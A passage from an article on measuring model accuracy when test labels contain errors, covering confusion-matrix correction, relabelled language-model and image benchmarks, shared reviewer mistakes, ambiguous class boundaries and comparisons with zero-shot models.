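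$$N_{ak}=\sum_j J_{aj}T_{jk},\qquad\text{so}\qquad J=NT^{-1}.$$

The sum of the diagonal of $J$, divided by the number of examples, is clean accuracy.

Take 1,000 foxes and 1,000 dogs. Annotators label a random 20% of the foxes "dog" and make no mistakes on dogs. A model that recognises 90% of the foxes and 95% of the dogs would be expected to produce these counts:

| | Recorded "fox" | Recorded "dog" |
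|---|---|---|
| Predicted "fox" | 720 | 230 |
| Predicted "dog" | 80 | 970 |

The score is $(720+970)/2{,}000=84.5\%$. Only 80% of foxes are labelled "fox", so the 720 in the top row represent $720/0.8=900$ foxes. Of these, 180 are labelled "dog", which leaves $230-180=50$ real dogs in that row. The same calculation for the bottom row gives 100 foxes and 950 dogs. The corrected accuracy is $(900+950)/2{,}000=92.5\%$, which matches the true accuracy.

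Now suppose that the 200 mislabelled foxes are all in snow, and that the model also often misclassifies foxes in snow. It correctly identifies 100 of them, 760 of the other 800 foxes and 850 of the dogs. Its clean accuracy and its score both happen to be 85.5%. The error rates are the same as before, but the correction now gives 94.5%, which is nine points too high.

In extreme cases the result is obviously impossible. If the model called all 200 snowy foxes dogs, recognised every other fox and got 950 dogs right, the corrected accuracy would be 107.5%. Milder violations can't be detected this way, and they are likely because a blurred or unusual picture can mislead both an annotator and a model.

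Confident learning can estimate the matrix, but with the same blind spot. A relabelled sample of the test set gives a better estimate, but the same sample also allows the direct estimate of accuracy in the worked example, which needs no assumption about independence. The correction is most useful when reviewers have already measured the error rates of a labelling process and developers want to use them for new data from that process.

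### Relabelled language-model benchmarks

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) re-examined questions from 15 benchmarks on which language models had seemed to score close to the maximum. They gave each question to several models and inspected it by hand if any model's answer differed from the recorded one. They removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise faulty, and corrected any wrong recorded answers to the rest.

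Not counting a set of questions about images, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions (10%) and changed the answers to 26, so most of the faulty questions had no clear correct answer. For example, one arithmetic problem referred to ten stalls and later to twenty. The table shows five of the benchmarks, and its last column shows how much the average number of errors per model fell after the repairs.

| Benchmark | Questions | Removed | Answers changed | Fall in model errors |
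|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 48% |
| MMLU (high-school mathematics) | 270 | 2 | 0 | 5% |
| TabFact (statements about tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 | 75% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 10% |

On GSM8K, the average number of errors fell from 10.1 in 300 questions to 5.2 in 274, which raises accuracy from 96.6% to 98.1%. Vendrow and colleagues wanted to know which of the models' remaining failures were real, so they were right to check the questions where models disagreed with the benchmark. They point out that their counts of label errors are minimums, because they would miss any question on which every model gave the same wrong answer as the benchmark. This is less likely with several models than with one.

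Later corrections have often relied on the same kind of selection. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrects a benchmark of questions about long documents, starting from questions that one system answered confidently but scored zero on. Its creators have not audited a random sample, so the benchmark's overall error rate remains unknown.

In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) revised a benchmark that tests whether a system can choose the meaning of a word in context, such as whether "bank" means a riverbank or a lender. A panel of models flagged suspicious items, and three lexicographers reviewed them independently. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 items, requiring agreement from at least two of the three. The best language model scored 95.6% on the corrected benchmark, and the differences between the three leading model families were not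 statistically significant.

Philippov and colleagues also used language models to relabel a training collection and retrained three older systems on it. The systems' scores rose by several points on test sets that had not been relabelled. A new model trained on the relabelled collection scored 90.5% on the corrected benchmark, but they treat this result with caution because the same language model had helped relabel both the training data and the benchmark.

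The effect of correcting labels on rankings varies. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected part of BIRD, a benchmark in which systems turn questions into database queries. The rankings before and after the correction were only weakly correlated. For the system CHESS, the corrections turned at least 26 answers from wrong to right and at least four from right to wrong.

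Rankings changed much less on ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images chosen because a model kept getting them wrong. Guo found that 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. Rescoring those ImageNet images against the classes people had found in them changed the best model's accuracy by about one point and moved the top ten models by at most two places.

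### Reviewers who make the same mistake

The interval in the worked example allows for sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes. If the reviewers share the misconception behind half of the wrong labels among the agreements, they would find 24 errors in a sample that contains 48. Clean accuracy would then be 85.6%, well below the interval.

Adding reviewers reduces random errors but not errors that the reviewers share. If three people each make a random error on 10% of items, a majority of them is wrong on at most 2.8%. But if all three believe that foxes in snow are dogs, the majority is wrong on every snowy fox. Chew and colleagues give an example of a shared error in which annotators must judge claims true, false or unverifiable. Two annotators both label the false claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression "unverifiable", and do so again when asked a second time, which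 makes the wrong answer look reliable.

Reviewers with different training from the original annotators are less likely to share such a misconception. Evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the item, such as a biopsy result for a scan, is better still. Including items with well-established answers makes it possible to measure how many errors the reviewers miss. In Guo's study, one annotator working blind found wrong labels on 41% of sampled ImageNet-Hard images from sources other than ImageNet. Correcting for the errors this annotator tended to miss raised the estimate to 57%.

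Language models are a risky substitute for human reviewers. On ImageNet-A, another set of images that a classifier had got wrong, the annotator's labels gave an error rate of 10%. Two language models acting as judges gave a rate of only 4.0% and missed most of the errors the annotator had found.

### When the classes are unclear

Two careful reviews can also disagree because they draw the boundaries between classes differently. Two projects have relabelled ImageNet's validation set. In one, people drew a box around every noticeable object, and in the other, they accepted or rejected classes suggested by models. The projects found label error rates of 11.1% and 15.7% respectively, and they agreed on only 86% of the images about whether the recorded label was right. A difference of a few percentage points between accuracy on the original labels and a relabelled estimate may therefore depend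 on the rules the reviewers followed.

In the word-meaning benchmark, the three lexicographers' agreement on hard items was only 0.537, where 1 would be perfect. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related meanings, both the experts' agreement and the models' accuracy rose. Some of the models' apparent errors came from distinctions too fine for experts to apply consistently.

Larson and Leach revised their class definitions for RVL-CDIP as new borderline cases came up. Their earlier review of 16,000 training pages had put the error rate at 8.1%, not counting pages that fitted several types. The full review found 9.0% on the training set, and sampling error explains only about 0.4 of the 0.9-point difference. They suggest that people notice more borderline cases when they see a whole category. Reviewers of a small sample should therefore recheck their early labels once the definitions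 are final.

It also helps to report how much the unsure cases affect the estimate. If reviewers in the worked example had marked 12 of the 400 agreements "unsure" and counted them as correct, treating them as wrong would lower clean accuracy by a further 2.9 points.

### Comparison with a model never trained on the dataset

Relabelling shows how often a model's predictions match wrong test labels, but not whether it learned those errors from the dataset. A model that never trained on the dataset provides a comparison, as the zero-shot models did for RVL-CDIP. If its predictions match the wrong labels about as often as the trained model's do, the errors may be confusions that any model would make.

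Two models' scores on the original test set were a poor guide to their scores on new pages. DiT, an image model trained on RVL-CDIP, scored 92.8% on that collection's test set, while SigLIP 2, which had not trained on it, scored 54.0%. On Larson and Leach's pages from other sources, DiT scored 71.2% and SigLIP 2 93.1%. The new pages were mostly recent and all clear examples of their type, so label errors alone don't explain the reversal.

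An untrained model can also make the relabelling more efficient. Suppose that in the worked example it disagrees with the recorded label on 1,500 of the 9,500 agreements, and that 30% of those labels are wrong, compared with 1.5% of the other 8,000. Sampling 200 items from each group and weighting the results by group size gives the same estimate of clean accuracy, with an interval of about ±1.6 points instead of ±2.2. Reviewers would also find about 63 wrong labels instead of 24, so they would be more likely to notice what the errors have in common.

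The sample from the 8,000 is still necessary because the untrained model may make the same mistakes as the annotators. A large language model's original training data may also include a public benchmark and its answers, in which case the model isn't really untrained.
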